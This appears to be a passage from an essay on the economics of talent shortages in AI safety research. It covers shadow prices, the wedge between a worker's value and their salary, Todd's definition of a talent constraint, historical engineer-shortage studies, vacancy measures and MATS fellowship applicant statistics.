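Real fields change more gradually than this one, because their inputs can partly replace one another and the best projects tend to get funding first. A more serious problem is increasing returns to scale, which Koopmans calls the method's most conspicuous limitation. If a new laboratory needs six seniors before it can produce anything, the first five may be worth nothing individually. A funder who looked only at the value of one more senior would never start the laboratory.

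### When money can buy the missing people

The field with 60 seniors and $12 million unspent has so far had no way to turn that money into seniors. If it can hire seniors from outside for $0.7 million a year each, and each can supervise four projects costing another $0.8 million, the total is $1.5 million per new senior. The $12 million then pays for eight new seniors and 32 more projects, and the field's output rises from 240 to 272.

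Money is now scarce. Another $1 million pays for two-thirds of a senior and the projects that go with them, so it is worth 2.67. An extra senior whose salary is already covered is worth only 1.87, down from 4, because they save the field $0.7 million, which is now worth 1.87.

A higher salary wouldn't change the basic result. Even if seniors cost $3.2 million each, the spare money would pay for three more of them and 12 more projects, and in this example it has no better use. Real funders can save the money for next year or spend it on another cause, so they may reasonably refuse to pay that much. A shortage that lasts despite plenty of money usually has other causes too.

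Sometimes raising pay attracts few new people, and existing staff have to get the raise too. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an organisation with ten equally paid staff that raises salaries by 10% to attract one more. For fairness it gives everyone the raise, so the eleventh person costs about twice the old salary. In our field, suppose the 60 existing seniors each wanted $0.1 million more when the newcomers arrived. Raises paid from the spare money would use up half of it, so the field could hire four new seniors instead of eight. Raises of $0.2 million each would use up all of it, and the field could hire nobody.

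New people also take up the time of the people already there. The charity evaluator GiveWell described this in *We can’t (simply) buy capacity* (2013). It had enough money to hire but was still short of staff, because senior people had to find, train and assess every recruit. It could take 6 to 12 months or more from the start of a search to the recruit's first day, and hiring often reduced capacity in the short term.

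Suppose each new senior in the example takes up half a year of an existing senior's time in the first year. Each hire then adds a net half a senior and two projects for $1.1 million, so the $12 million adds about 22 projects instead of 32. If each newcomer takes up a full year of a colleague's time, no amount of money can add supervised projects this year, though it may add many in later years.

Benjamin Todd gave different reasons in 2015, in 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. At the time, several funders wanted to support AI safety research but saw too few people able to do it. Todd argued that higher salaries wouldn't help much, because the skills took many years to learn and few people were interested. He added more tentatively in a footnote that funders would struggle to buy useful work from computer scientists who didn't care about the risks,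 because the questions were poorly defined and it was hard to tell from day to day whether a researcher was making progress.

Training time can explain a shortage that follows a sudden rise in funding, but not one that lasts much longer than the training, unless demand keeps growing faster than people can learn. Lack of interest also depends partly on pay, since students choose their subjects with some idea of what each pays. The difficulty of judging the work seems to explain a lasting shortage better, but it applies mainly to open-ended research. GiveWell found it much easier to buy bookkeeping and simple web development, where it could say exactly what it wanted and check that it had got it.

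Employers may also just be offering too little. Kellogg Insight's *When You're Stuck on "Help Wanted"* reports on a model of why firms with vacancies don't raise wages. Benjamin Friedrich, who helped create the model, says some wage should be able to clear the market. The researchers concluded that the firms most likely struggled to hire because of their own misjudgement.

A single organisation can also gain senior staff by paying more, even when the field as a whole can't. In a discussion of *Offering higher salaries than social-sector peers*, a former chief economist at the research organisation IDinsight describes senior staff leaving charities for better-paid jobs at the foundations that fund those charities. If the eight seniors in our example had come from elsewhere in the field, the field would still have 60, though those who moved might do more good in their new jobs.

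### The wedge between value and price

To compare a person's value with their salary, we need both in the same unit. If one more senior is worth v and $1 million is worth w, the senior's shadow price in money is v/w million dollars. The *wedge* is the difference between this figure and the price actually paid:

wedge = v/w − salary

The table gives the wedge for three versions of the field, assuming that a senior costs $0.7 million.

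| Situation | Value of one more senior | Value of $0.7m more | Senior's shadow price in money | Wedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seniors, no outside hiring | 4 | 0 | no finite figure | no finite figure |
| 60 seniors at first, outside hiring possible | 1.87 | 1.87 | $0.7m | 0 |
| 100 seniors, no outside hiring | 1.33 | 2.33 | $0.4m | −$0.3m |

When the field can't hire from outside, a little spare money is worth nothing to it, so v/w has no finite value. In practice, it could pay $11.2 million for one more senior and spend the remaining $0.8 million on that person's four projects without giving up any existing work. Once the field can hire freely, it keeps hiring until the wedge disappears.

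With 100 seniors the wedge is negative. Another senior would still help the field if someone else paid the salary, but the $0.7 million would help it more.

Economists who study quotas use the term "virtual price" for much the same thing. It is the price at which a producer who could choose any amount would choose the amount it has. Guyomard and Mahe (1993), in *Producer Behaviour under Strict Rationing and Quasi-Fixed Factors*, apply the idea to European farming, where quotas limited milk production. A smaller supply of a fixed input raises its virtual price.

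Producers also respond less to the price of one input when they can't adjust another. Suppose the running cost of a supervised project in our field falls by half, to $0.1 million. Without outside hiring, the field still runs 240 projects and has more money left over. With outside hiring, it goes from 272 projects to about 371. So cheaper computing power or lower junior salaries achieve little while nobody can hire seniors.

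Atkinson's *Shadow Prices* lists many possible causes of wedges, including employers' market power, union rules, taxes and prices that are slow to change. Some textbooks define a shadow value with the price already subtracted. *The Shadow Value*, for instance, defines the shadow value of a firm's fixed capital as the extra revenue from one more unit minus its cost. This is negative if the firm has more machinery than it wants and can't sell it. A laboratory that had signed a long lease for too many computer chips would be in the same position.

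### Testing Todd's definition of a talent constraint

Under the definition of "talent constrained" in Todd's 2015 post, a cause is constrained by a type of talent if adding a paid worker with that talent "would create much more progress than adding funding equal to that person's salary". In the notation above, this means that v is much larger than w × salary, or equivalently that v/w is much larger than the salary. A talent constraint in Todd's sense is therefore a large positive wedge.

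By this definition, the original field is constrained by seniors. It no longer is once it can hire from outside at $0.7 million, because adding a senior is then worth the same as adding the money. The field with 100 seniors doesn't meet the definition either, even though seniors are still a binding constraint there. The definition requires that another senior would help much more than the money, not just that more seniors would help.

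"Paid worker" leaves open who pays. If someone outside the cause pays the salary, the worker adds v. If the cause pays it from existing funds, the worker adds v minus the value of the salary, so v must be more than twice that value for the worker to add more than the same sum in new funding. Who pays makes little difference in practice, since Todd asks for "much more" progress.

Todd also suggests a version of the definition for economists that compares two elasticities. A cause is talent constrained if output responds much more strongly to a 1% increase in the talent than to a 1% increase in "funding required to pay for that talent at market rates". With S seniors, funding F and output Y, these elasticities are vS/Y and wF/Y. Their ratio is vS/(wF), while the original definition uses v/(w × salary). The two ratios are equal when F is the total payroll for that talent, salary × S.

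Todd's wording fits this reading, but someone who used the cause's whole budget for F could reach the opposite conclusion. If seniors in the field with 100 of them cost only $0.2 million each, one more senior adds 1.33 to output, twice as much as another $0.2 million. Yet a 1% increase in seniors raises output by 0.4%, and a 1% increase in the $60 million budget raises it by 0.6%. The budget seems to matter more only because 1% of it is $0.6 million, three times the cost of a senior.

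The error grows as the skill becomes rarer. Suppose a cause with a $100 million budget employs five specialists at $0.2 million each, and another specialist would be worth 50 times that salary. A 1% increase in specialists would still raise output only half as much as a 1% increase in the budget. The original definition is safer because it compares the value of one more person with one salary.

In a 2018 post, 80,000 Hours advised people to name the specific skill a field lacks rather than "talent" in general. The example supports this advice, because the original field is limited by its number of seniors but has 160 juniors without posts. A junior who heard only that the field was "talent constrained" might well quit a job to enter it and end up without a post too. 80,000 Hours also pointed out that an organisation can be limited by a skill, by money, by both or by neither. If neither limits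 it, some other input must, such as management.

The post also gives a definition that some organisations use, under which an organisation is talent constrained if someone who could take a job there would typically contribute more by taking it than by earning to give. This compares v with the value of the person's likely donations, so the answer depends on what that person could earn elsewhere. 80,000 Hours acknowledges the problem in a footnote. Two organisations might gain equally from filling their most important vacancies, one for a chief operating officer and the other for a community organiser. The second would seem more talent constrained only because community organisers usually earn less elsewhere and so could donate less.

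This comparison is still the right one for a person choosing between the two options. In the original field, money is already left over, so the dentist who gives away $80,000 a year adds nothing, and one more junior also adds nothing. With 100 seniors, the same donation adds about 0.27, while another junior still adds nothing. One more senior adds more than the donation in both cases.

The gap between a researcher's value and their salary can also differ among people who do the same job. 80,000 Hours asked four professors of biomedical research how much annual funding they would give up for an "especially good researcher". The lowest answer was about £100,000, and two were in the millions. Todd later explained, in 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, that the best researchers often produce far more than others but that laboratories effectively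 have to pay them the same. Four answers are too few for a reliable figure, but if Todd's explanation is right, an ordinary researcher may be worth roughly their salary while an outstanding one is worth many times as much.

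## What salaries reveal about scarcity

Salaries are easier to observe than shadow prices, and in a competitive market the two are closely related. Suppose a software firm expects its first engineer to add $300,000 a year to its revenue, the second $250,000, the third $200,000 and the fourth $150,000. If engineers cost $190,000 a year, the firm hires three. When many firms compete for the same engineers, the salary settles near the value of the marginal product, which is what one more engineer would add to revenue. The salary rises if customers want more software or if engineers leave for other work. In such a market, the salary can be used to estimate roughly what another engineer is worth, because the wedge between the two is close to zero.

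Research meets few of the conditions under which salaries reveal scarcity. Most research has no customers, so a laboratory can't compare a researcher's salary with the revenue they bring in, and pay depends on what funders will spend. Salaries can lag years behind demand. Researchers often accept less for work they care about, some employers must follow fixed pay scales, and one funder may supply much of the money. Even where companies compete freely for researchers, they pay for what a researcher adds to profits, which may have little to do with what the field needs.

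### Blank and Stigler's test

In the 1950s, American employers and officials complained of a shortage of engineers and scientists. The economists David Blank and George Stigler examined this complaint in *The Demand and Supply of Scientific Personnel* (1957). *Can occupational labor shortages be identified using available data?* (Veneri, 1999) explains that people used the word "shortage" in several senses. Some meant that the country had fewer engineers than it needed to meet a social goal, and others meant that employers couldn't find enough engineers at current salaries. For a free market, Blank and Stigler preferred to define a shortage as the number of workers growing more slowly than the number employers would want at recent salaries. Competition then pushes pay up, so they tested for a shortage by checking whether engineers' pay had risen relative to pay in other occupations.

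The Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*, a critique of the shortage claims, summarises the results. Since 1939, engineers' pay had fallen relative to that of doctors, dentists, lawyers, manufacturing workers, and even clergymen and schoolteachers. Blank and Stigler noticed a small recovery after 1950 but dismissed it as "hardly more than a minor cross current in the tide".

Folk (1968), in *The Shortage of Scientists and Engineers*, repeated the main comparison with later data and found that the recovery had continued into the 1960s. Folk concluded that "Blank and Stigler simply published too soon." The result still depended on the comparison group, since engineers had gained on manufacturing workers and on wage earners as a whole since about the Korean War, but not clearly on other professions. Aeronautical and electrical engineers were persistently scarce, while chemical,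 civil, mining and industrial engineers were plentiful.

Someone applying the test to AI safety would face the same choices. Safety researchers' pay could rise faster than the average worker's but more slowly than that of other machine-learning specialists, and an average over all safety staff could hide a shortage of senior researchers.

Adding other indicators doesn't make the test much more reliable. Veneri looked for American occupations in which, between 1992 and 1997, employment grew at least 50% faster than average, pay grew at least 30% faster, and unemployment was at least 30% lower. Only seven of 68 occupations met all three conditions. One was special education teaching, where schools had long reported severe shortages. Pay there rose 24%, compared with 13% for all workers. For the other six, which included airline pilots and purchasing agents, Veneri found little or no other evidence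 of a tight market.

### A shortage that lasts while pay climbs

Kenneth Arrow, one of the economists who introduced the CES function, disagreed with Blank and Stigler. In *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (1959), he and Capron pointed out that complaints about a shortage of engineers dated only from the years after the Korean War, so the recent rise in pay mattered more than the trend over half a century. They also explained how employers could have unfilled posts for years even as pay rose.

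When demand keeps growing, a shortage can persist even as pay rises. In the textbook account, higher pay removes the shortage, but here the salary that would fill every post keeps rising too, and actual pay may never catch up. Arrow and Capron called this a "dynamic shortage". It occurs when demand rises quickly and persistently, few new workers respond to higher pay, and salaries adjust slowly. Salaries adjust slowly because employers need time to realise that they can't fill their posts at current salaries and to decide on a raise, and workers need time to find out what other employers offer.

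Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, works out the mathematics for many linked markets. With a single market, let X be the number of unfilled posts and p the salary. Employers raise pay in proportion to the number of unfilled posts:

dp/dt = kX

At unchanged pay, demand outgrows supply by e posts a year. Each extra dollar of pay removes m unfilled posts, because it attracts some workers and leads employers to want fewer. So

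dX/dt = e − mkX

The number of unfilled posts therefore approaches e/(mk), and the annual rise in pay approaches e/m.

Suppose demand outgrows supply by 40 posts a year, every extra $10,000 of pay removes 20 unfilled posts, and employers raise pay by $200 a year for each post they can't fill. The shortage grows until there are 100 unfilled posts. Pay then rises by $20,000 a year, which removes 40 unfilled posts, but growing demand adds 40 more. Pay stays $50,000 below the level that would fill every post.

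If employers react twice as fast, there are only 50 unfilled posts and pay is only $25,000 too low, but pay still rises by $20,000 a year. Arrow shows that this holds more generally. The eventual rate at which pay rises depends on supply and demand, while the speed of reaction affects only the size of the shortage. A steady rise in relative pay is therefore good evidence that demand is growing faster than supply, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how many posts are unfilled.

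The timing of pay rises can also mislead. In the first version of the example, if demand stopped outgrowing supply, pay would keep rising until it had made up the missing $50,000. If employers never raised pay, unfilled posts would increase by 40 every year, but Blank and Stigler's test would show no shortage.

### When extra funding goes into pay

A funder who responds to a shortage by spending more may raise pay without getting much more research. If the number of scientists can't grow quickly, government and industry mostly end up bidding for the same people. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) examined this possibility for American government spending on research and development. About three-quarters of such spending goes on salaries, according to *Introduction to "U.S. Engineering in a Global Economy"* (Freeman and Salzman, 2018).

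Goolsbee compared scientists' and engineers' wages in the Current Population Survey, a large government survey of American households, with government research spending. More spending raised wages significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was closely tied to defence. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, did not get this raise, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*. A general boom in engineering is therefore less likely to explain the result. The contrast also resembles the split between scarce and plentiful specialties that Folk had found decades earlier.

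Goolsbee concluded that, because of the higher wages, the usual estimates of how well research spending works may be 30 to 50% too high. If the usual method predicts 100 extra units of research, the true figure would be between 67 and 77. The rest of the money goes to scientists who would have done the work anyway. However, average pay may have risen partly because more capable people entered these jobs, in which case some of the extra pay did buy better research.

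The size of the effect depends on the *elasticity of supply*, the percentage by which the number of researchers rises when pay rises by 1%. If this elasticity is h, a 1% larger salary budget raises the number of researchers by about h/(1 + h)% and their pay by about 1/(1 + h)%. Suppose a field employs 100 researchers at $100,000 each, and its salary budget rises from $10 million to $11 million.

| Elasticity of supply | Extra researchers | New salary | Cost per extra researcher |
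|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $110,000 | no sum is enough |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | $106,600 | $310,000 |
| 1 | 4.9 | $104,900 | $205,000 |
| 4 | 7.9 | $101,900 | $126,000 |
| infinite | 10 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

If researchers are equally productive, the extra $1 million buys less than half as much research at an elasticity of 1 as it would with unlimited supply, and about a third as much at 0.5. The salary therefore understates the cost of adding a researcher. At an elasticity of 1, a funder who budgeted $100,000 for each additional researcher would get about half as many as planned.

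Other employers pay more as well. Goolsbee argues that government spending crowds out private research by raising the wages of scientists at firms that receive no government money. In a small field, a large new funder could similarly reduce what everyone else's donations buy. But if the new recruits come from companies trying to make AI more capable, a funder worried about AI may be glad to have slowed that work.

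Labor supply usually responds more to salaries over a longer period. When American oil companies raised starting salaries for petroleum engineers in the early 2000s, the number of graduates began to climb within two or three years. By 2015 it was five times what it had been in 2005–2006, according to Freeman and Salzman. Two leading departments had tried to limit the growth, but others admitted enough students to offset this. Universities ended up producing more petroleum engineers than the industry was hiring, just as oil prices fell. Freeman had described this kind of cycle in 1971, explaining that it occurs because students respond to current salaries several years before they look for jobs.

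In AI safety, supply has probably responded much more at the junior level than at the senior level. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations and training programmes have written about hiring, projects that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026. It also finds that experienced researchers who could supervise them are hard to recruit. A funder who offered both groups higher pay might get many more junior researchers within a year or two, but few additional senior ones at first.

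### Why pay can understate scarcity

Scientists may accept lower pay in return for freedom to choose their projects and publish the results. The amount they give up is hard to measure because the best scientists tend to get both higher salaries and more freedom. A simple comparison of jobs could therefore make freedom appear to come with extra pay.

Scott Stern got around this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by comparing different offers to the same person. Williams describes the study in *Scientific workforce* (2015). Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoc at a leading university or medical centre and looking for a long-term job. The main sample was 164 offers to 66 people, each of whom had received more than one. For each offer, Stern recorded the salary, whether the employer allowed researchers to publish, how strongly it encouraged them to, and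 whether the applicant could continue their existing research.

Across all the offers, science-oriented jobs paid slightly more, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. When Stern compared only offers to the same person, the science-oriented jobs paid about 17% less (the main estimate was −0.19 on the logarithm of salary), which Williams rounds to 20%. The pattern was similar among jobs outside universities, so it wasn't just a difference between academic and industrial pay. Accepted offers also looked much like rejected ones, which makes it less likely that employers weren't serious about the low offers.

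Part of the discount may be an investment in higher pay later rather than a matter of taste, because publishing lets biologists show future employers what they can do. The sample was also small and consisted only of biologists. Safety researchers may care more about reducing a danger than about publishing, and Stern's figure doesn't measure how much pay they would give up to reduce it.

This discount makes salary comparisons between fields unreliable, because equally able people with equally rare skills earn different amounts. It doesn't by itself create a wedge, since a group that can hire freely at the lower salary will keep hiring until the wedge disappears. But it can hide how expensive growth will be. Once a safety group has hired everyone who would accept less to do its work, it must offer the next recruit more, and may have to raise everyone else's pay to match.

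Employers can also overestimate how much their work appeals to people. In the 1950s, according to Folk, American officials believed that scientists preferred working for the government. But scientists and engineers surveyed by a government committee rated government as only slightly better than industry, or no better, even on working conditions and scientific freedom. A public AI institute that relied on its mission to make up for low pay could make the same mistake.

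A dominant funder can also hold pay down. In the table above, at an elasticity of 1, an extra researcher costs about $205,000 even though the salary is about $105,000, because everyone else gets a raise too. A funder that pays for the whole field bears that full cost, so it stops hiring once another researcher is worth less than $205,000. With many small funders, each pays little more than the new person's salary, because the other funders pay for most of the raises. Together they keep hiring until another researcher is worth only about the salary. So under a single funder, pay could be only half of what another researcher is worth.

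AI safety has some of the conditions for this, since Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the philanthropic money. But it doesn't set most salaries itself, and it encourages the groups it funds to plan for higher pay. Researchers can also leave for companies and government institutes. The Mises Institute's summary makes a similar point about engineers, who changed jobs too often for any one employer to hold down their pay. The effect is probably strongest for people whose experience is valuable mainly to safety nonprofits, such as those who run training programmes for new researchers.

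Some employers have rules that keep pay low. American schools in the 1950s and 1960s often had a single salary scale for all teachers, so they couldn't offer mathematicians more even when industry did. Folk reports that unqualified or untrained teachers ended up teaching a substantial part of high-school mathematics. Universities had a similar difficulty with professors of engineering and physics. Folk calls this a "controlled price" shortage and traces it largely to beliefs about fairness. Nonprofits may limit pay for the same reason, or because they worry that high salaries will look bad to donors.

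Low pay can harm an organization long before many people leave. A company paying below the going rate can keep much of its experienced staff, as Folk observes, but it risks gradually losing its best people. Because quality is hard to measure, managers may not notice until raising pay is no longer enough to reverse the decline. A nonprofit could therefore keep all its posts filled and still run short of people able to lead a project.

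### Why pay can overstate scarcity

AI companies bid for skills that increase their profits. Someone who can train a large model, find out why it misbehaves and make it follow instructions more reliably may be useful to both a safety group and an AI company. Suppose one more such researcher would be worth $250,000 a year to safety funders and would add $600,000 a year to a company's profits. If companies bid the salary up to $500,000, it is twice what the researcher is worth to the funders, who should probably spend the money on something else.

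Pay in safety can therefore rise without any change in the field's own needs. Arrow's model covers several occupations whose workers can partly replace one another, such as mathematicians, physicists and engineers. When demand grows for some of these occupations, pay eventually rises in all of them. If AI companies want more machine-learning engineers, nonprofits will have to pay more for theirs, even if another engineer would do no more for safety than before.

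Information security is a likely example. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, nearly half of the AI company posts on 80,000 Hours' job board required security skills. Companies need security staff to protect customers' data and trade secrets, as well as to keep dangerous models from being stolen. High pay for these staff shows that employers badly want them, but it doesn't show how much of their value comes from making AI safer.

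This doesn't mean that company safety teams do less valuable work. A researcher there may have access to models that nobody outside the company can study, and may influence how the company releases them. These are good reasons to think the work matters, but the salary provides little further evidence that it does.

### Comparing pay in AI safety

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that pay often doesn't track scarcity within the field, because the hardest jobs to fill often aren't the best paid. It places operations among the hardest roles to fill and describes a shortage of *fieldbuilders*, the people who recruit and train newcomers or help donors decide what to fund. Yet technical jobs typically pay better. The review gives this as one reason why people who run university AI safety groups usually hope to become researchers, even though they would be natural recruits for fieldbuilding.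 The pay gap may therefore be making the shortage of fieldbuilders worse.

This evidence gives a reason not to rank roles by salary. It can't establish which role is scarcest, because part of it comes from interviews and unpublished data, and the review's writer works in fieldbuilding.

Comparisons between employers need even more care. A company's offer may include shares that are hard to value, while a government institute may offer a good pension but require citizenship or a security clearance. The same job title can also cover different levels of experience. A fair comparison would match jobs by duties, seniority and location, and count the whole package rather than just the advertised salary.

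Suppose such a comparison found that nonprofits paid $200,000 for work that AI companies paid $400,000 for. The gap could mean that the companies hired more capable people, that nonprofit staff valued their independence highly, that nonprofits had capped their salaries, or that the work raised the companies' profits. If caps are the cause, a funder might attract good people quickly by paying for higher nonprofit salaries. If the companies gain more from the work, matching their pay could be a poor use of the funder's money.

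Data on declined offers would help to separate these explanations. Comparing the offers that the same researcher received from a nonprofit and a company would hold ability constant, as in Stern's comparison. If someone turns down $400,000 to work for $200,000, the other advantages of the nonprofit job must be worth at least $200,000 a year to them. If most people with both offers choose the company and give pay as the reason, the nonprofit's salaries are probably limiting its hiring.

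A nonprofit has to work out whether a raise is worth the cost. Suppose it makes ten offers at $200,000 and six people accept, but eight would have accepted at $240,000. Since all eight would get the higher salary, the nonprofit's salary bill would rise from $1.2 million to $1.92 million, and the two extra researchers would cost $360,000 each. If almost everyone already accepts at $200,000, a raise can attract few more people from the same pool, and the nonprofit needs more candidates it would want to hire.

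Resignations provide similar evidence about existing staff, but who leaves and where they go also matter. Losing two of its best researchers may hurt a group more than losing five average ones. The field loses their work altogether if those two leave to build products, but it may lose little if they join a company's safety team, and may even gain if they have better computing power and models to study there.

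## What unfilled jobs and rejected applicants reveal

Suppose a laboratory wants to hire three engineers at $150,000 each. Ten people apply, but the laboratory thinks only one is good enough, so two posts stay open. It could fill both by taking the next two applicants, or perhaps by offering $200,000 and attracting stronger ones. A *vacancy* is a post that an employer would fill at the pay on offer if it found someone who met its chosen standard. The two vacancies show that the laboratory wants more engineers than it can get at that pay and standard. They don't show what another engineer would be worth, or how good the rejected applicants were.

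### Counting vacancies

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey*, the official American measure, counts a post as a vacancy only if work is available in a specific position, someone could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting from outside. The last condition matters a great deal for research, because a group that would gladly take five more juniors but has nobody to supervise them won't advertise, and so has no vacancies by this measure.

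The *vacancy rate* is the number of vacancies divided by the total number of employees and vacancies. In the United States, it fell to 1.7% in 2009 and reached 7.4% in March 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Measuring Job Openings in the U.S. Labor Market*.

Employers with the same vacancy rate can have different problems. If conditions are steady, the number of vacancies equals the posts opened each month multiplied by the average number of months it takes to fill one. An organisation with 100 staff that opens four posts a month and fills each in two months has eight vacancies, a rate of 7.4%. Another of the same size that opens one post a month and takes eight months to fill it has the same rate, but only the second is struggling to hire.

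*Time to fill* separates these cases, but it can mislead. Suppose an organisation advertises ten posts, fills eight in two months each and gives up on the other two after a year. The average for the filled posts is two months, which leaves out the two that were hardest to fill. Slow paperwork also lengthens the time to fill, even if good candidates are plentiful.

Counting online advertisements is less reliable than asking employers. As the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in an article about its survey of employers, they can advertise the same job on many sites and in many cities, and may leave the advertisement up after hiring someone. Nobody seems to publish a comparable survey for AI safety, so most of the evidence comes from job boards, interviews and anecdotes.

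### The Beveridge curve

The *Beveridge curve* plots the vacancy rate against the unemployment rate. It normally slopes downwards, because in a boom employers have many vacancies and few people are looking for work, while in a recession the opposite is true. When there are many vacancies, a small number of job-seekers suggests that workers are scarce, while a large number suggests that something is preventing them from filling the jobs.

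A simple model explains the shape. Suppose U job-seekers and V vacancies lead to A√(UV) hires a month, where A measures how well the market matches people to posts. If 20 people a month leave their jobs and start looking for new ones, the number of job-seekers stays steady only when employers also hire 20 a month. With A = 0.5, √(UV) must then be 40. There could be 40 vacancies and 40 job-seekers, or 80 and 20, or 20 and 80. If matching becomes half as effective, √(UV) must rise to 80 and the whole curve moves outwards, for example from 40 of each to 80 of each.

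The totals can look just as bad when matching works well. Suppose the market consists of seniors and juniors who can't do each other's jobs. In each group, ten people a month start looking for work, and A is still 0.5. If employers mostly want seniors, there might be 80 vacancies and 5 job-seekers at the senior level, and 5 vacancies and 80 job-seekers at the junior level. Someone who saw only the totals, 85 of each, would calculate that A was 0.24 and conclude that matching was less than half as effective as it is. This market needs more seniors, whereas a badly matched market might benefit from a better job board.

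### Applicants and places in AI safety

AI safety appears to have many vacancies and many job-seekers. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the spring 2026 review of hiring evidence, organisations struggle to find senior researchers, heads of operations and grantmakers. Many research fellowships, which train newcomers through supervised projects, accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people are due to finish technical fellowships in 2026, and the review's best guess is that several hundred more finish governance fellowships each year.

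These numbers are large for a field that, by McAleese's count, grew by only about 700 people between 2022 and September 2025. Even if hiring is now several times faster, one year's fellows could easily outnumber the new posts, although some fellows may complete more than one programme or return to university.

Some of these figures are hard to check. The 3% acceptance rate comes from the reviewer's own unpublished research, as does the finding that at least a few governance programmes left places unfilled despite plenty of applications. In its discussion of technical research, the review reports the same of "many" fellowships but gives no number.

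MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives figures for one of the best-known fellowships, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. Of the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026, 804 reached mentor review, and mentors ranked 189 of them. Of those, MATS offered places to 126 (5.7% of all applicants) and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

The waiting list suggests that MATS ran out of places before it ran out of people its mentors would accept. With more mentors, it could probably have taken more fellows. A programme with empty places would gain nothing by adding another unless it also found more suitable applicants or lowered its standard.

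Low acceptance rates also exaggerate how many people are competing, because most people apply to several programmes. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same ten programmes, which have 30 places each. Every programme accepts 3% of its applicants, yet 300 of the 1,000 people get a place. Adding up applications over several years makes the exaggeration worse. About 26% of applicants for summer 2026 had applied to MATS before, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*

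Hundreds of applications for one job are no longer unusual. Axios (2026) describes American job-seekers facing many competitors and "ghost jobs", advertised posts that nobody seems to be filling. A high number of applicants per post is therefore weak evidence about AI safety in particular.

### Too few people to supervise

In late 2025, MATS interviewed hiring managers, research leads and funders in 23 interviews. It concluded that technical organisations are short of senior people who can supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring gets worse, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who need very little supervision.

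Suppose a senior researcher has 12 hours a week for supervision. Some candidates would produce 1 unit of research a year with six hours of help a week, and others would produce 1.2 units with two hours. The senior can supervise two of the first kind, who would produce 2 units in total, or six of the second, who would produce 7.2. As long as enough candidates who need only two hours apply, the group will reject those who need six, even if their work would be worth more than their salaries. Like the 160 juniors without posts in the earlier example, the rejected candidates would be useful if someone had time to supervise them.

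If this explanation is right, senior posts should stay open for a long time, while the few junior posts should fill quickly. Adding a supervisor should also lead to several junior hires. Newcomers can need a lot of supervision. MATS's own programme, for example, has about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows.

The interviews give impressions rather than measurements, and relatively few were about governance. Because MATS trains newcomers, it has little reason to exaggerate how hard it is for them to find work. But it might prefer to blame that difficulty on a lack of supervisors rather than on the quality of its fellows.

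MATS also found that some larger organisations had the capacity to grow but couldn't because of internal headcount limits. They would appear in the data as employers with no vacancies, even though a shortage of people or supervision wasn't what limited them.

The wider technology industry has a similar split. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, hiring managers say they can't find highly skilled engineers, usually senior ones, while new graduates have more trouble getting hired. AI tools may be part of the reason in both AI safety and the wider industry. The people MATS interviewed said that experienced engineers notice when AI-generated code is badly designed, whereas juniors often accept it. They expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. If they are right, finding more supervisors would help today's juniors less than the numerical example implies, because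 organisations would also have less work for juniors to do.

### Too few experienced generalists

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes a similar split in operations and fieldbuilding. Anecdotally, many openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the organisation's expectations. Organisations can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside the field, but they want programme managers who already know it. Heads of operations and chiefs of staff seem especially scarce, because most candidates are either committed juniors or experienced people who don't share the organisation's mission.

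An unfilled senior operations post can also hide other vacancies. Someone has to organise recruitment, contracts and payroll before an organisation can take on many more researchers. A good head of operations might therefore allow it to hire several, but until it finds one, it may not advertise the research posts.

The evidence for this shortage is thinner than the evidence about supervisors. Much of it is unpublished, including five interviews with senior operations staff.

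Organisations may also be looking in too few places. The review says almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders exist outside the AI safety community. When a reader questioned this, the reviewer replied that such people exist but are hard to find, because they share no professional community and their job titles vary. A second reader still found the claim "astounding" and pointed to tens of thousands of people who do similar work in environmental, labour, religious and other movements.

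How much this matters depends on how long an outsider needs to learn about AI safety. If a few months are enough, organisations are overlooking people they could use, but if it takes years, experienced generalists really are scarce. Organisations could test this by hiring some experienced outsiders and comparing their work after six months with that of people hired from within the field.

### High standards and noisy selection

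An employer can also create its own shortage by asking too much of applicants. Suppose a fellowship has an empty place, a mentor with free time and enough money for another stipend. It should leave the place empty only if the best remaining applicant would contribute less than the mentor's time and the stipend could contribute elsewhere. That might be true of some programmes, but it would be surprising if many of them had to turn away 97% of applicants for this reason.

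A programme with a sensible standard may still struggle to tell which applicants meet it. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts. MATS summarises this as less than 25%, although two of the three figures are higher. Each figure is based on fewer than 70 fellows, so the differences between them may be due to chance.

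MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that if you pick one successful and one unsuccessful applicant at random, the successful one has the higher score on a standard coding test 70 to 78% of the time. Among those admitted, however, test scores had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02.

MATS takes this as a reason to drop the test or give it less weight. But only admitted fellows have ratings, which weakens the case. Someone who gets in despite a poor coding score probably has other strengths, such as good publications. Good coders may therefore do no better than bad ones among fellows, even if coding ability would predict performance well among all applicants. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* similarly notes that the correlation in another comparison would probably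 be higher in the full pool.

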